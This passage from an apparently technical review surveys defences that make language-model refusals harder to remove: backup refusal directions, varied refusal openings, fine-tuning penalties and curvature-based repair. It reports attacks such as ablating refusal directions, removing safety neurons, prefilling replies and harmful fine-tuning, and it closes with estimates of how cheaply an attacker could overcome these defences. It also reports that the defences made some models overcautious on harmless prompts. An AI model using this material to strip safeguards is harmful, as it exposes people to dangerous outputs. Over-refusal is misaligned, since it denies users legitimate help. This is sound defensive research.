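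This is weaker evidence about weight space. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't measure how widely their training spreads refusals. Even if it spreads them over more neurons, it may not spread them over more directions, because a single direction can involve the weights of many neurons.

### Giving refusals a backup

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applies a similar idea to activations. The method finds a refusal direction, blocks it throughout the network, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then finds the direction the model now uses, blocks both directions, and trains again, repeating this for up to ten rounds. A second training objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

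Training reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 28% to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Average accuracy on general tasks fell by less than one point in every model, but some models became overcautious. Llama 2 7B's compliance with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't fell from 72% to 46%, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 100% to 76%.

The low success rate may not be due to the backups. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist harmful changes to its activations without building separate refusal directions, had a 2.1% success rate on the same tests, and the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

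Removing refusal directions is a more specific test. In Llama 3 8B, blocking all ten directions found during training raised the harmful-response rate only from 0% to 1%. A comparison model, trained with only the latest direction blocked in each round, reached 97%. So the method creates backups. But this was an easy test, because the model had been trained to refuse with those ten directions blocked. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction and blocked only that one, the rate was 17%. That is far below the original model's 93%, but it shows that blocking a single direction still weakens refusal.

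They also removed safety neurons, and this experiment comes closest to the question of sloppy directions. In three of the four original models, removing these neurons raised the harmful-response rate to at least 85% while general accuracy dropped by less than 8%. After the defensive training, accuracy had to drop by about 19% before any model reached that rate. The defence therefore made it harder to disable refusals without visibly damaging other abilities, possibly because refusals came to share more weights with those abilities. If so, ordinary quality checks would be more likely to reveal a loss of safety, even if the defence failed to prevent it.

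The worst result came from starting the model's reply with a few words of agreement. Llama 3 8B, which had the best results against jailbreaks, then gave harmful answers 83.5–87.5% of the time, while three of the other models did so at most 5.5% of the time. In Llama, the backups seem to protect the initial refusal much better than the rest of the reply.

### More varied first words

The first words of refusals may also explain why refusal depends on so few directions. Training on a refusal pushes the last layer's activations towards the pattern for its first token. If every refusal begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", all the examples push in much the same direction.

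Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a table with one row per example, it is

sum of squared singular values / largest squared singular value

A stable rank of 1 means all the rows lie along one direction. If each row only marks which first token an example uses, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first tokens. If the rows are gradients with respect to the weights, the stable rank is the sum of the empirical Fisher matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it also describes how concentrated the curvature is.

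To test whether varying the openings of refusals helps, Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between one and 16 different first tokens per copy. Labunets compared the copies when each first reached a refusal rate of at least 60%. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations and reduced the effect of removing the refusal direction.

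This supports the suspicion that stock wording partly explains why Guo and colleagues found curvature more concentrated for refusals than for answers to science questions. Changing the wording of training data is also among the easiest defences to apply. But the evidence comes from one small model and an attack that removes a single direction. Removing several directions might work better for an attacker, and so might fine-tuning. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

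### Keeping updates on a safe line

The defences so far change a model before anyone fine-tunes it. AsFT changes the fine-tuning instead. To the usual loss, Yang and colleagues add the penalty

λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where ΔW is the weight change and C keeps the part of it that lies along the line from the unaligned model to the safety-trained one. Movement along the line is free, and movement away from it is costly.

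They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples, of which 900 were news articles to classify and 100 were harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful responses, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
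| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

The penalty's benefit didn't fade with more data as ASAM's did, at least in Llama 2 with up to 2,500 examples. At 2,500 examples, the harmful-response rate was again 4.0%. One likely reason is that the penalty acts at every step, whereas earlier flattening only changes the starting point.

AsFT also reduces usefulness less than one might expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, in which removing parts of a finished weight change reduced mathematical skill along with harm. AsFT applies a penalty during training, which lets the model learn its task through other weight changes. On the same four models, average accuracy was 87.8% with AsFT, 88.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 84.8% with Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto safer directions. On mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, AsFT cut Llama 2's harmful-response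 rate from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the line matters by reversing the penalty, so that it applied to movement along the line instead of movement away from it. Harmful responses stayed frequent no matter how strong they made the penalty. They take this as support for the narrow safety basin.

A much simpler explanation also fits the results. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along the line. Penalizing movement in every other direction is therefore almost the same as penalizing total distance from the original weights. The reversed penalty, which applies only along the line, would barely restrict these updates, so it would fail whether or not the line had anything to do with safety. The share along the line may be larger in practice, because the method applies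 C to whole weight matrices and may keep more than one direction in each.

A penalty of the same strength on total distance would be a better control. The nearest comparison in the paper is Lisa, another defence that limits how far the weights drift. Lisa's better version averaged 19.7% harmful responses, against 7.6% for AsFT, so the line may help, but Lisa also differs from AsFT in other ways.

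### Penalizing only the stiff directions

A Fisher-weighted penalty follows more directly from the diagnosis. It adds a multiple of Springer and colleagues' overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, to the fine-tuning loss. This penalizes movement along stiff safety directions more than equally long movement along sloppy ones.

Researchers have tested such a penalty on guard models, which screen text for other AI systems. These models can lose their safety behaviour completely. The refusal rate of one, IBM's Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%. A rate of zero could mean that a guard approves everything or that it no longer gives a readable verdict, and the second failure is much easier to notice. To show that stiff directions are what matters, the weighted penalty would have to preserve safety better than an unweighted one that allows the same amount of learning.

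### Repairing a model afterwards

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a repair for models that have already lost some of their safety. It raises the loss on harmful text while limiting the damage to useful tasks, with the step

Δ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the loss on useful data. Dividing by curvature makes the step long where useful tasks are insensitive. If g is equally large along two principal directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, the weights move 10,000 times as far along the second. The repair thus relies on directions that are sloppy for useful tasks but still affect harmful responses.

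Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly with low-rank updates. To repair them, they approximated H⁻¹ from a series of gradients and by default allowed the loss on useful data to rise by at most 0.1. A rise of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 10%. After the repair, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5 7B to 1.5% and Llama 2 7B to none. With the best competing method, the rates were 8.1%, 3.4% and zero.

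These results fit the idea that safety can change along directions that have little effect on other tasks. They don't show that the repair needs curvature, because a few ordinary safety examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. Comparing the curvature-based step with a plain gradient step that reduces performance on useful tasks by the same amount would isolate what curvature adds. Bach and colleagues also tested the repaired models against prefilled replies and random weight noise, neither of which resembles another round of fine-tuning.

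### Careless users and determined attackers

The usefulness of these defences depends on who controls the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can add a penalty during training and repair the model afterwards, even if a customer's data are harmful. In this setting, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 6.0% of the time with AsFT, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, when a fifth of the examples were harmful. Yang and colleagues report that the model stayed safe with up to 60% harmful data.

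Someone who downloads the weights can skip both the penalty and the repair, and careless users may do so because they haven't heard of either. In either case, only changes made before release can help. Tests of those changes have mostly involved noise, rounding, prompts and the removal of neurons or directions. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against.

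Changing the geometry probably offers limited protection against an attacker. Even if a defence divided safety curvature by 100, an attacker whose updates move directly along the sensitive directions would need only about ten times as much training. If the updates instead turn toward those directions gradually, as in Springer and colleagues' theory, displacement along them grows with the square of training time, so about three times as much training is enough. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would still have cost less than $2 at ten times the price. The lower curvature could still protect a careless user who trains briefly on harmless data.

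Spreading refusal over many neurons or backup directions has a similar limit. A model's log-odds of refusing a particular request are still a single number, and one direction in weight space lowers that number fastest. Gradient descent can find this direction without identifying the separate parts. Suppose the log-odds depend on one direction, and a defence spreads the same total influence equally over ten perpendicular ones. Removing one of the ten takes away only a tenth of the influence, but an attacker who moves along all ten at once has to go only √10, or about 3.2, times as far to get an answer.
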